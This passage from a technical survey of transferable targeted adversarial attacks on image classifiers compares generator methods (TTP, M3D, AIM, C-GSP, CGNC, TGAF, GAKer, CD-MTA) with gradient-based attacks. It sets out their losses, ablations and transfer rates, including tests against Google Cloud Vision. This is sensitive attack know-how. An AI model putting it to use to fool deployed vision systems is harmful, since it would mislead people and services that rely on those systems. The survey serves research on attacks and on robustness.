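Naseer and colleagues also tested TTP by adding its parts one at a time. They attacked a VGG-16 trained on photos repainted in artistic styles, which makes it harder to attack. With only the basic matching loss, TTP succeeded more than twice as often as GAP and CDA. Adding the blur helped a little, and adding the transformed copies helped much more. In a related test, the copies raised average success from 17.8% to 30.3% on this VGG-16 and from 63.5% to 78.8% on an ordinary one. The gains were uneven. On the ordinary network, success for "hippopotamus" rose from 43.9% to 94.9%, while "grey owl" gained only 0.2 points.

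### M3D: two surrogates that learn to disagree

M3D starts from an upper bound on how often an attack can fail. Let h_s be the surrogate, h_b the victim and f_t an imaginary classifier that assigns every image to the target. E(h, h′) measures how much two classifiers differ on the altered images. The derivation takes two steps. The victim's distance from the target can't be greater than its distance from the surrogate plus the surrogate's distance from the target:

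E(h_b, f_t) ≤ E(h_s, f_t) + E(h_s, h_b)

The attacker can't measure the last term without the victim. But if both models belong to a set H of classifiers that do the task well, their difference can't exceed the largest difference between any two members of H. This gives

E(h_b, f_t) ≤ Ê(h_s, f_t) + sup_{h,h′∈H} Ê(h, h′) + Ω

The hats mark averages over a sample of images, and Ω is a small correction for using a sample.

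With VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the victim, TTP missed the target on 1.46% of images on the surrogate and 72.82% on the victim. Making the attack even stronger on VGG-19 could hardly have helped, because by the first inequality the two models must have disagreed on at least 71% of the altered images.

The full bound is more useful as motivation than as a guarantee. Two classifiers can agree on almost every ordinary photo and still classify altered images very differently, so the largest disagreement in H may be close to total. In that case, the bound would hold even if the attack failed every time.

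Zhao and colleagues estimate the disagreement by training two surrogates, D₁ and D₂, alongside the generator. Both start as pretrained networks with the same architecture. The training uses three losses:

L_d = E‖D₁(G(x)) − D₂(G(x))‖₁

L_a = E[CE(D₁(G(x)), t) + CE(D₂(G(x)), t)]

L_c = E[CE(D₁(x), y) + CE(D₂(x), y)]

L_d is the disagreement on altered photos, L_a measures how far both surrogates are from the target label, and L_c is their error on clean photos. The two sides take turns on each batch:

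1. With the surrogates fixed, the generator minimises L_a + L_d. It tries to make both surrogates choose the target and give similar outputs.
2. With the generator fixed, the surrogates minimise L_c − L_d. They try to disagree about the altered photos while still labelling clean ones correctly.

The generator may find a pattern that both surrogates classify as "airplane" only because of a shared quirk. One surrogate can then lose that quirk without getting worse on clean photos, which increases the disagreement between them. The generator then has to find a pattern harder to unlearn, such as one that real airplanes also have. Unlike TTP, M3D needs correct labels for its training photos. Without them, the surrogates could disagree by becoming bad classifiers.

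The gains over TTP were largest where TTP had done worst. For attacks transferred from VGG-19, success rose from 27.18% to 68.41% on ResNet-152 and from 32.63% to 68.43% on WideResNet. Starting from ResNet-50, two trainable copies did about as well as TTP's four frozen ResNets (93.87% against 92.63% on WideResNet). Zhao and colleagues took the TTP figures from the original paper. They probably used the same ten target classes, although their description of the test suggests all 1,000, which would have required 1,000 generators.

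They also tested Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns ten labels per image, with 100 altered photos for each of five targets. M3D got the target or a similar label into the list for 38% of photos on average, and TTP for 12%. The criterion was generous, since the label "dog" counted as a match for "bulldog". ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so some of the original photos would have passed without any attack.

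### How much of the gain comes from the loss?

M3D's ablation helps to separate the loss from the rest of the training. All these generators learned from ResNet-50 or copies of it:

| Victim | GAP | TTP | One fixed surrogate | Two trainable surrogates, no L_d | Full M3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 58.47% | 78.15% | 71.26% | 76.86% | 92.41% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.72% | 81.64% | 81.73% | 85.07% | 94.39% |
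| ResNet-152 | 64.89% | 80.56% | 78.36% | 79.51% | 93.85% |
| WideResNet | 61.82% | 78.25% | 78.88% | 80.19% | 93.87% |

A second surrogate on its own adds only 1 to 6 percentage points. The disagreement loss adds another 9 to 16, so it accounts for most of M3D's improvement.

The generator in the column for one fixed surrogate apparently uses plain cross-entropy, much like GAP, yet it beats GAP by 10 to 17 points and matches TTP on two of the four victims. Something other than the matching loss must therefore explain a good part of TTP's lead over GAP. The blur during training is a likely candidate, since GAP doesn't use one.

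Yang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their conditional generator uses cross-entropy, a tanh projection and a blur during training. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, it beat TTP on all six victim models by 1.5 to 11.3 points. TTP's loss may still have an advantage on harder victims. On a ResNet-50 trained only on repainted photos, TTP reached 30.17%, compared with 24.18% for M3D's version with one fixed surrogate and 12.96% for GAP.

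### AIM: giving the generator a picture of the target

TTP's generator never receives a target picture as input. Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, give theirs one at every use. The attacker supplies the photo to be altered and a guiding image, for example a picture of an owl. At several layers, small convolutions turn a resized copy of the guiding image into a scale α and a shift β, which adjust the generator's feature map f:

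f_new = (1 + α) · f + β

The training loss has two parts. One compares logits, written here as z:

L_logit = ½ ‖z(x′) − z(guide)‖² + ½ max(0, m − ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖)²

It pulls the altered photo's logits towards those of the guiding image and away from those of the original. The push away from the original stops once the distance reaches m, which is only 0.2. Because there are 1,000 logits, even a slight change probably exceeds that, so this term may matter very little. The other part compares features from a middle layer of the surrogate, using cosine similarity:

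L_feature = cos(r(x′), r(x)) − cos(r(x′), r(guide))

Li and colleagues tested the same three animal targets as TTAA. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, AIM reached the target on an average of 57.5% of images across nine unseen models, compared with 36.5% for TTP and 33.1% for CDA. These averages exclude the surrogate, which the published averages include. AIM took 7.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.0 for CDA and 543.5 for PGD.

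AIM's lead over TTP is hard to judge because TTP did unusually badly in this test, reaching only 29.87% from ResNet-152 to VGG-16. The TTAA researchers measured 76.54% for TTP from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 with the same three targets. The different surrogate seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues trained their own generator for one pass through the data and don't say how long they trained TTP.

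Within AIM, the feature loss helped more than the logit loss. The average over all ten models was 16.51% with the logit loss alone, 42.08% with the feature loss alone and 61.51% with both. The choice of guiding image also affected the results. For "great grey owl", random images gave 57.16% and hand-picked ones gave up to 65.11%. The image that CLIP, a model that links images and text, rated as the best match for the target gave only 51.20%. Li and colleagues didn't test the new losses without the guiding image, so some of the improvement may come from the losses alone.

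### Do generators paint features of the target class?

TTP and AIM assume that a perturbation transfers when it contains features that many classifiers associate with the target. Poursaeed and colleagues had noticed in 2017 that GAP's perturbations resembled the target class. Yang and colleagues tested the idea by removing the photo. They used a generator trained on Inception v3 to produce perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet photos, and stretched each perturbation δ to the full range of an ordinary image:

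image = 255 · (δ + ε) / 2ε

With ε = 16, a change of −16 becomes 0, no change becomes mid-grey and +16 becomes 255, so the pattern is about eight times as strong as in the attack. Classifiers that the generator hadn't trained on gave these images an average target-class probability of 0.46 (DenseNet-201), 0.44 (Inception v4) and 0.35 (ResNet-152). For perturbations from MIM, a gradient-based attack, the average was below 0.01.

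The unseen classifiers therefore detected the target class in the pattern itself. The gradient attack also made its surrogate output the target class, but its changes to the image did not have that effect on other models.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with TTP and M3D, and counted how often the unseen model chose the target. The right-hand columns show the ordinary attack, with the perturbation added to a photo:

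| Surrogate → victim | TTP, pattern alone | M3D, pattern alone | TTP, on photos | M3D, on photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 → ResNet-50 | 10.58% | 17.62% | 47.07% | 81.44% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 16.20% | 31.56% | 69.60% | 95.22% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 33.96% | 53.73% | 84.42% | 95.36% |

M3D transfers better than TTP, and classifiers also recognise its patterns more often, as the explanation predicts. But ResNet-50 recognises M3D's patterns from VGG-19 only 17.62% of the time, while the attack succeeds on 81.44% of photos, so recognisable features can't be the whole explanation. The patterns may be harder to recognise because they are stretched and shown on a grey background, which makes an odd image. The perturbation may also use what is already in the photo, for example by turning an existing edge into part of a goose.

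Generators may not adapt much to each photo. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) found that two well-known generators, LTP and BIA, often add nearly the same pattern whatever the photo shows. Both are untargeted and learn to disturb one middle layer of VGG-16. That layer has 512 channels, each responding to some visual feature. LTP strongly disturbed only one of them and left about 83% largely unaffected. The eight channels it disturbed most all respond to similar circular textures, and LTP's images are full of circles. Such an attack transfers only if the victim model also depends on that kind of texture.

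Nakka and Alahi trained a separate generator for each channel and kept the 40 best. With a budget of 10/255, the best one changed the label on an average of 84.0% of images across 16 convolutional networks, compared with 71.5% for LTP. The rate rose to 93.9% if the attacker could try ten of the generators on each image.

Repetition may do less harm in a targeted attack, because the generator is supposed to produce features of one class. Naseer and colleagues say that TTP adds different patterns to different photos, and their example images support this, though they don't measure it. GAP's results suggest that adapting the perturbation to the photo helps, since its tailored perturbations averaged 89.1% and its fixed patterns 52.0% under the same budget. But those results are for the surrogate, and none of these studies compares the two approaches for targeted transfer.

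Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Black-box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, give another reason to think that the photo matters. They looked inside untargeted generators and found that the early layers keep the outline of the object, while later layers blur it. Attacks that preserved the object more consistently from layer to layer tended to transfer better. During training, they therefore compared the generator's early features with those of a "teacher", a copy whose weights are a running average of the generator's own:

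θ_teacher ← η · θ_teacher + (1 − η) · θ

They report that adding this to existing attacks improves transfer. The object's outline became more stable in five of the six generators they measured, but less stable in the sixth, LTP, where the variation between layers rose from 2.59 to 2.98. They didn't test targeted generators, which have to retain information about the object in the photo while adding features of a different object.

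## How can one generator aim at many classes, including new ones?

One generator can aim at many classes if it takes the target as a second input, alongside the photo. But success falls as the number of classes grows, and a generator that receives targets only as labels can't aim at a class it wasn't trained on. Since 2019, researchers have tried several forms of this second input, including labels, text descriptions and example pictures.

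### The cost of one generator per class

GAP, CDA, TTP and M3D all need a separate generator for each target class. Training each TTP generator uses about a million photos, counting repeats, so covering ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 1,000 generators and about a billion photos. Yang and colleagues left such generators out of their 1,000-class comparison for this reason.

AI-GAN already used one generator for up to 100 classes, but only on small images and without testing transfer. *GAP++* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adapted GAP similarly. Its network condenses the photo into features and joins the target label to them just before the layers that build the perturbation. The same network can also make untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer will do, if the label is set to all zeros.

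On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.2, GAP++ reached its five test targets on 11.6% to 13.3% of images, compared with 11.5% to 12.5% for five separate GAP generators. Sharing one network across targets doesn't seem to have lowered the success rate, but neither attack worked well. GAP++ cut the classifier's accuracy to 50.5%, so most of the errors were digits the attacker hadn't chosen. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that GAP++ transfers weakly to other models.

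Han, Dong and colleagues had already tried this on ImageNet with MAN, described in *Once a MAN* (2019). MAN adds the target class to the generator's intermediate features, and one network covers all 1,000 classes. *Once a MAN* leaves better transfer to black-box models for future work. According to Yang and colleagues, MAN's designers also said that too many categories make transfer hard.

### How C-GSP takes in the target

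The conditional generator by Yang and colleagues, called C-GSP, was built for transfer. Its objective is

min_θ E[CE(f(x + G_θ(x, c)), c)],  with ‖G_θ(x, c)‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the frozen surrogate and CE is cross-entropy. A single-target generator has nearly the same objective, but with c fixed. Here the average runs over random photos x and random target classes c, so one set of weights θ has to work for every pairing.

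The network receives the target class as a one-hot label, a list with a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other. A small mapping network turns this list into a vector w of M numbers. The generator's encoder turns the photo into N feature maps, each H by W. The program copies w to every position, which gives M more maps, and stacks them with the photo's N maps. The remaining layers turn the N + M maps into a perturbation, and a tanh projection keeps it within the budget.

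With those extra maps, the next convolution adds a weighted sum of w to a weighted sum of the photo's features at each position. Because w is the same everywhere, so is its contribution, except at the edges. The class can therefore strengthen some filters and weaken others across the image. "Airplane" might strengthen the filters that draw wings and weaken those that draw feathers, but w doesn't indicate where the wings should go.

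Training follows the same cycle as for a single-target generator, except that each batch pairs 32 random photos with 32 independently drawn target classes. The mapping network turns each class into its vector w. The loss compares the surrogate's output for each altered photo with the target class assigned to that photo, so the photos need no labels.

Yang and colleagues also tried BigGAN, a GAN that makes whole images from random noise and a class label, as the generator, but it did very poorly even on the surrogate. Their usual generator did very poorly there too when they trained it on noise instead of photos, which suggests that it needs a large and varied set of real pictures.

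Those pictures can look quite different from the ones under attack, though. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, a generator trained on 50,000 comic-book images reached its target on 60.4% to 63.0% of images across three unseen models, compared with 73.2% to 81.9% for one trained on ImageNet. (These rates are well above C-GSP's usual averages, so the test probably used an easier target.)

### What happens as the number of classes grows?

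In the main test, one C-GSP generator targeted eight classes on 1,000 photos, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Trained on Inception v3, it reached the target on an average of 51.1% of images across six unseen models, from 40.0% on GoogLeNet to 66.9% on Inception v4. Eight separate CDA generators averaged 45.1%. With training on ResNet-152 instead, C-GSP averaged 47.0% and CDA 40.7%.

One network can evidently handle eight targets at least as well as networks trained for one target each. The comparison doesn't rule out that sharing a network lowers performance, because C-GSP also uses the tanh projection and blurs the perturbation during training, and CDA does neither.

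Yang and colleagues found that success held up for a moderate number of classes, then declined as they added more. They attribute this to the limited capacity of one generator. When they trained a generator to target similar classes, its loss fell more slowly and its images transferred worse than with dissimilar classes. They attribute this to interference between the targets. Two breeds of dog, for example, would probably need nearly the same pattern, and the generator would have to learn the small difference between them.

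For all 1,000 classes, they therefore trained 20 generators with 50 dissimilar classes each. To measure similarity, they represented each class by its weights in the surrogate's last layer and computed a similarity Lᵢⱼ for every pair, which is 1 for identical classes and close to 0 for very different ones. They then drew each group with a determinantal point process, a random procedure that favours variety. The probability of drawing a group S is

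P(S) ∝ det(L_S)

where L_S is the table of similarities within the group. For a group of two classes, the determinant is 1 − L₁₂². If the similarity is 0.9, this gives 0.19, and if it is 0.1, it gives 0.99. The procedure is therefore about five times as likely to draw the dissimilar pair. It can't separate similar classes completely, since each of the 20 groups must take about five of ImageNet's many dog breeds.

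In the 1,000-class test, each photo had its own random target. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the 20 generators averaged 29.1% across the same six models, from 22.9% on GoogLeNet to 37.4% on Inception-ResNet-v2.

The fall from 51.1% to 29.1% probably has more than one cause. Each generator had 50 targets to learn instead of eight, but the targets were also different, and some classes are much harder to reach than others. Measuring the effect of capacity alone would require testing the same eight targets with both kinds of generator.

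### CGNC: describing the target in words

A one-hot label contains no information about what the class looks like, so the generator has to learn that from the surrogate. In *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) supply a description instead. Their generator, CGNC, puts the class name into the phrase "a photo of a {class}" and passes it through CLIP's text encoder, which returns 512 numbers. Because CLIP was trained on pictures paired with captions, classes that look alike tend to get similar numbers.

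CGNC uses this text embedding in two places. A small network condenses it to 16 numbers, and the encoder joins these to the photo's features at several depths. The decoder receives the full embedding through cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the generator's features, while the keys K and values V come from the text. This generally lets each part of an image draw on the text information most relevant to it, but CLIP supplies only one vector per phrase. If each photo attends only to its own phrase, the softmax is taken over a single item, whose weight is always 1. The layer would then add the same information to every part of the image, much as C-GSP does, but later in the network.

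Fang and colleagues report a headline gain of 21.46 percentage points for CGNC over C-GSP, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim. CGNC reached the target on 85.66% of images, and they give 64.20% for C-GSP, but Yang and colleagues had reported that figure for a different network, DenseNet-201. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion, because when Fang and colleagues compared the two attacks on 50,000 photos, CGNC scored 86.69% on DenseNet-121 and C-GSP 62.61%, a gain of 24.08 points.

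It is less clear that the text explains the gain. Fang and colleagues also trained versions of CGNC with one-hot labels in place of the text, without cross-attention, or with both changes. The table compares them with C-GSP, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate:

| Generator | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Inception v3 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | 45.9% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 64.2% |
| CGNC, one-hot labels, no cross-attention | 56.55% | 51.09% | 47.44% | 74.65% |
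| CGNC, text, no cross-attention | 56.64% | 54.29% | 49.73% | 75.99% |
| CGNC, one-hot labels, cross-attention | 50.55% | 50.49% | 44.55% | 73.38% |
| Full CGNC | 63.36% | 62.23% | 53.39% | 82.69% |

Even without text or cross-attention, CGNC beats C-GSP by about 10 points on each model, so something else must account for roughly half of the improvement. The likely explanation is that CGNC also trains on transformed copies of the photos, which helped TTP a great deal. The text adds at most about 3 points without cross-attention, but 9 to 13 points with it.

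CGNC also handles many classes better than C-GSP. At 200 classes, it led by 14.71 points with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Fang and colleagues say that, with Inception v3, five CGNC generators covering 200 classes each would do about as well as 20 C-GSP generators covering 50 each.

CGNC still needs plenty of data and a large perturbation budget. With only a quarter of ImageNet's training images, its average success rate with ResNet-152 as the source model fell from 58.40% to 37.88%. Halving the perturbation budget to 8/255 cut its success rate from 85.66% to 45.83% on DenseNet-121 and from 63.36% to 21.46% on VGG-16.

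### Turning a generalist into a specialist

An attacker who cares about one class can take the trained multi-target generator, fix the text to that class and train it for five more passes. Fang and colleagues found that this sometimes backfired, because the perturbation came to depend on small regions of the image. They therefore hid random patches of the perturbation during the extra training, much as TTAA does, and call this masked fine-tuning. The averages below cover eight target classes and six unseen models:

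| Surrogate | Eight-class generator | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 52.8% | 60.5% | 70.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 58.4% | 62.4% | 68.8% |

The masks matter about as much as the fine-tuning. The strongest single-target method in the comparison, DGTA-PI, averaged 52.8% and 65.4% success from the same two surrogates. For one of the eight target classes, however, plain fine-tuning lowered success from 51.05% to 42.65% with Inception v3 as the surrogate, and adding the masks brought it back only to 49.13%.

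This method needs one long training run and a short one for each class of interest. For eight classes, Fang and colleagues estimate that it saves more than 100 passes through the data compared with training eight generators from scratch.

### A rough picture in place of a vector

Both C-GSP and CGNC condense the target into a list of numbers with no spatial layout. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* argues that this loses too much detail. It reports that both generators' perturbations for the target "barometer" lacked the pointer and scale marks. For "fig", most of the pattern sat near the edges of the image.

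Two small demonstrations fit the idea that an attack needs complete features and enough of them, though each is a single example. With the buttons covered in a photo of a trench coat, ResNet-152 gave "lab coat" a probability of 0.80 and "trench coat" only 0.15. Adding more sea lion patterns to another photo raised the probability of "sea lion" from 0.87 to 0.99.

TGAF, a generator presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, gives the target a spatial layout. Once per class, before training, it sends the class name and a short description to Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model. It keeps the model's internal representation, a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each. TGAF then fuses this grid with the photo's features, partly through cross-attention. Because the grid has many positions, different parts of the photo can take in different parts of the target.

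During training, TGAF divides the perturbation into nine blocks and hides two at random. The remaining seven must still produce the target class, which encourages the generator to draw complete features in several places.

Liu and colleagues used the same eight targets, budget and six victims as before, so their results line up with the earlier ones:

| Surrogate | C-GSP | CGNC | TGAF |
|---|---|---|---|
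| Inception v3 | 51.1% | 52.8% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 58.4% | 64.3% |

The C-GSP column needs some care because its figures for these models exactly match the original paper's, although Liu and colleagues say that they reran all the rival attacks. Fang and colleagues measured much lower rates for C-GSP on two of the victims, Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. In their test on 50,000 photos, CGNC led C-GSP by an average of 9.8 points for attacks from Inception v3, which is more believable than the 1.7 points in the table.

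TGAF's lead over CGNC is large with Inception v3 as the surrogate and modest with ResNet-152. The masks seem to account for much of this lead. Without them, TGAF's average from ResNet-152 drops from 64.3% to 60.0%, only 1.6 points above CGNC. Liu and colleagues didn't test the same network with a text vector in place of the grid, so we can't tell how much the spatial layout contributes.

TGAF's extra transfer came with little measurable loss of image quality compared with CGNC. PSNR is 28.0 dB for both, while TGAF is slightly worse on SSIM (0.801 against 0.814) and LPIPS (0.199 against 0.186).

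### GAKer: an example picture as the target

A generator that takes one-hot labels can't aim at a new class, because it wasn't trained on that class's label. *Any Target Can be Offense* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAKer, a generator that instead takes a picture of the target as its second input. The attacker can supply a picture of something GAKer was never trained to target. AIM also uses a picture of the target, but to help it aim at a class it was trained on.

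A copy of the surrogate without its final classification layer turns the target picture xₜ into a list of features. Small networks adjust this list and add it to every block of the generator. The loss compares features instead of labels:

L = D(h(x′), h(xₜ)) + 0.5 · D(h(δ), h(xₜ)),  where D(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b)

Here h is the surrogate without its last layer. The first term brings the altered photo's features under h close to those of the target picture, and the second does the same for the perturbation δ alone. Neither term uses a class label, so the generator could in principle learn a general rule for copying features from one picture to another.

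Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 ImageNet classes, with 325 pictures of each, and kept the other 800 classes for testing. Choosing 200 classes with dissimilar features, rather than choosing at random, raised success on those classes by 16.52 points, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the victim. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' findings on interference.

The table compares the seen and unseen classes, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

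| Victim | C-GSP, seen | C-GSP, unseen | GAKer, seen | GAKer, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 itself | 87.06% | 0.05% | 96.61% | 41.69% |
| ResNet-152 | 55.68% | 0.14% | 83.36% | 23.05% |
| VGG-19 | 52.09% | 0.15% | 82.20% | 26.02% |
| DenseNet-121 | 64.59% | 0.06% | 81.95% | 23.80% |
| Inception v3 | 24.09% | 0.04% | 34.27% | 5.85% |

C-GSP's success on unseen classes is about what random guessing would give. GAKer does far better, but it still loses more than half of its success when the class is new. Across all eight models in the test, including the surrogate, its average falls from 58.71% to 16.40%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave its cause to future work. (Their text gives 41.69% as the rate on VGG-19, but their table shows that it belongs to ResNet-50.)

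GAKer did badly on unseen classes when it was trained on only 10 or 50 classes. It reached 49.45% on unseen classes against the surrogate when trained on 500, but Sun and colleagues decided that the improvement over 200 wasn't worth the extra training.

The ability to target any class may also reduce success on familiar ones. Sun and colleagues trained ten TTP generators for each surrogate, one per class, and compared them with GAKer on the same ten classes. GAKer's average success rate was higher with ResNet-50 as the surrogate (65.41% against 58.51%), but TTP's was higher with VGG-19 (36.98% against 25.51%) and DenseNet-121 (64.85% against 59.45%).

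### Were the unseen classes really unseen?

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, argue that tests like these leak information about the target classes. GAKer's generator never trained on the 800 test classes, but the surrogate that processes the target picture was trained to recognise all 1,000. When the attacker supplies a picture from an "unseen" class, the surrogate can already extract the features that distinguish that class.

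They make a similar criticism of attacks that claim to work across datasets, including CDA, TTP, TTAA and CGNC. The generator may train on paintings or comics, but its loss comes from a surrogate trained on ImageNet, as the victim was. If the owner of a private model keeps its training data secret, an attacker has no such surrogate. This is a fair criticism of how far those results apply. TTP's success with paintings shows that the images being altered need not come from the victim's training data, but the attacker still needs a classifier trained on the target classes.

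Their own generator, CD-MTA, avoids using the surrogate when it makes an adversarial image. One encoder, trained with the rest of the generator, processes both the photo and the target picture. At each position, the features z of the photo are then rescaled and shifted with values computed from the target picture:

z_new = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z at that position, and γ and β come from the target picture's features at the same position. Unlike GAKer's feature list, this preserves the target picture's layout.

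The surrogate still guides training through the main loss, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the altered photo and the target picture in a middle layer of the surrogate. Gonçalves and colleagues tried several layers, and those with a 14 by 14 grid worked best. Later layers and the final logits did worse on new classes, probably because they are more closely tied to the classes the surrogate was trained on. A second, smaller loss makes the same comparison inside the generator's own encoder. It usually added a point or two at most, and the attack failed completely without the main loss.

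CD-MTA trained on the same 200 classes as GAKer. On the 800 unseen classes, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

| Victim | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 itself | 2.45% | 41.69% | 63.31% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.66% | 23.05% | 56.90% |
| VGG-19 | 1.84% | 26.02% | 33.40% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.09% | 23.80% | 34.64% |
| Inception v3 | 0.42% | 5.85% | 7.04% |

CGNC's failure is a little surprising, because it can accept the name of any class. But text describing a new class doesn't help much if the generator has never learned to generate that class. The comparison may also understate how well CGNC can perform, because Gonçalves and colleagues retrained it on 65,000 photos, and its success rate had dropped a lot when Fang and colleagues cut its training data.

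Gonçalves and colleagues don't report how often CD-MTA succeeds when the target is one of the 200 seen classes, so its gap between seen and unseen classes can't be compared directly with GAKer's. Instead, they tested for overfitting by aiming only at unseen classes and counting how many of the misclassified images ended up in one of the 200 training classes. The share was about 30% for CGNC and GAKer and about 20% for random noise, with CD-MTA close to the noise. Chance would also predict 20%, since 200 of the 1,000 classes are training classes. This suggests that CD-MTA doesn't favour the classes it trained on.

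The ImageNet test doesn't fully remove the leak either, because CD-MTA's surrogate was also trained on all 1,000 classes, and its middle layers shaped the generator during training. In a stricter test, the generator and surrogate were trained on ImageNet, and the victim models were trained on other datasets with classes that the first two had not learned as labels. The attacker supplied one picture of the target from the new dataset.

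CD-MTA got victim classifiers of bird species, aircraft models or car types to predict the target class on 4.83% to 21.11% of images, depending on the surrogate and the victim. CGNC and GAKer stayed below 2% in every case. For birds, CD-MTA's rate was 5.91% to 12.84%, which is weak but well above the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 classes.

The results on small images are weaker. With ResNet-50 as the source model, CD-MTA scored 11.76% on CIFAR-10 and 6.69% on STL-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so an attack that produced the same label whatever the target would average 10%. CGNC appears to do this, with rates of 9.86% and 10.24%. CD-MTA did better on SVHN, a set of house-number digits, reaching 19.26%.

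Training against three surrogates at once raised CD-MTA's success by about 10 points on unseen ImageNet classes and 5 points on the birds, aircraft and cars. GAKer can't easily do this, because its generator is built around the features of one surrogate.

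## Are generators better than gradient-based targeted attacks?

Generators are much faster per image, but they don't always transfer better. When both attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a gradient-based attack with a simple loss and 300 steps came close to the success rate of TTP, a generator. In a 2026 benchmark, the best gradient-based attack beat the best generator on six of seven undefended models. Generators still seem to do much better when the surrogate is a network whose gradients transfer badly, such as Inception v3.

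### Momentum, smoothing and random resizing

The plain iterated attack bases each step on one gradient of one image, so it easily picks up details that matter only to the surrogate. MI (also called MIM or MI-FGSM) adds momentum. It keeps a running total g of the gradients so far and moves in the direction of that total:

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇ₓJ(x′ₙ, t) / ‖∇ₓJ(x′ₙ, t)‖₁

x′ₙ₊₁ = Clip { x′ₙ − α · sign(gₙ₊₁) }

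The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Dividing each new gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, gives every new gradient the same weight. If the gradient for one colour value keeps changing sign, its contributions mostly cancel.

Momentum helps untargeted attacks a lot but does little for targeted ones. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the momentum attack MI for ten steps on ResNet-50. The untargeted version misled DenseNet-121 on 54.9% of images. The targeted version made ResNet-50 predict the target class on 98.1% of images, but it succeeded on only 0.2% with DenseNet-121.

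Two other additions, TI and DI, work more like data augmentation. TI smooths the gradient with a small filter, which approximates averaging the gradients of many slightly shifted copies of the image. DI randomly resizes and pads the image differently at each step, so over many steps the attack does little to reinforce a pattern that raises the target's score only at one exact size and position. TTP trains on transformed copies of images for the same purpose.

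Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, tested these additions separately on targeted attacks. DI alone gave substantial transfer, MI or TI alone made little difference, and all three together worked best. (Zhao also led the image-quality comparison of 23 transfer attacks, but a different Zhao led the work on M3D.)

### Three hundred steps instead of twenty

Researchers had usually stopped targeted attacks after 20 steps or fewer, as they did with untargeted attacks, which converge quickly. Zhao and colleagues let them run longer. They combined MI, TI and DI, used 1,000 photos with a budget of 16/255, and compared the usual cross-entropy loss with a "logit loss" that simply maximises the target's logit. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the target success rates were:

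| Steps | DenseNet-121, cross-entropy | DenseNet-121, logit loss | VGG-16, cross-entropy | VGG-16, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26.9% | 29.3% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 63.3% | 27.3% | 55.7% |
| 300 | 42.6% | 72.5% | 30.4% | 62.7% |

On DenseNet-121, the two losses differ by only 2.4 points after 20 steps but by 29.9 points after 300, so a test that stops at 20 steps misses most of the difference.

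Running attacks for too few steps can reverse their ranking. In a test with several surrogates, Po-Trip beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% on average after 20 steps, but cross-entropy led by 87.7% to 84.4% after 100 steps.

### Why cross-entropy stalls

Cross-entropy for the target class t can be written in terms of the logits z:

J = −log pₜ = −log( exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) ) = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

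Its gradient with respect to the target's logit is

∂J/∂zₜ = −1 + exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = pₜ − 1

The gradient therefore shrinks from almost −1 at the start of an attack to −0.01 at pₜ = 0.99, which is the problem that GAP's extra logarithm reduces. The surrogate soon becomes almost certain of the target, and after that the attack has very little gradient left to follow. The logit loss leaves out the softmax:

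L = −zₜ,  ∂L/∂zₜ = −1

This gradient stays at −1 no matter how confident the surrogate is, so the attack keeps strengthening the target class through all 300 steps. The extra confidence doesn't change the surrogate's prediction, but it gives the image a margin that may carry over to a different network.

Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by the shrinking gradient, but this can't be the whole explanation. The momentum formula divides each gradient by its own norm, and the sign function then discards what is left of its size. A gradient 100 times smaller produces exactly the same step. (If the other classes' probabilities total less than about 3 × 10⁻⁸, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic does round pₜ to 1, and the gradient on the target's logit becomes zero.)

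The two losses also push in different directions. For every class j other than the target, the gradient of cross-entropy is pⱼ. Suppose the surrogate gives airplane, the target, a probability of 0.99, wolf 0.009 and dog 0.001:

| Class | Cross-entropy gradient | The same, multiplied by 100 | Logit-loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −0.01 | −1 | −1 |
| Wolf | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0 |

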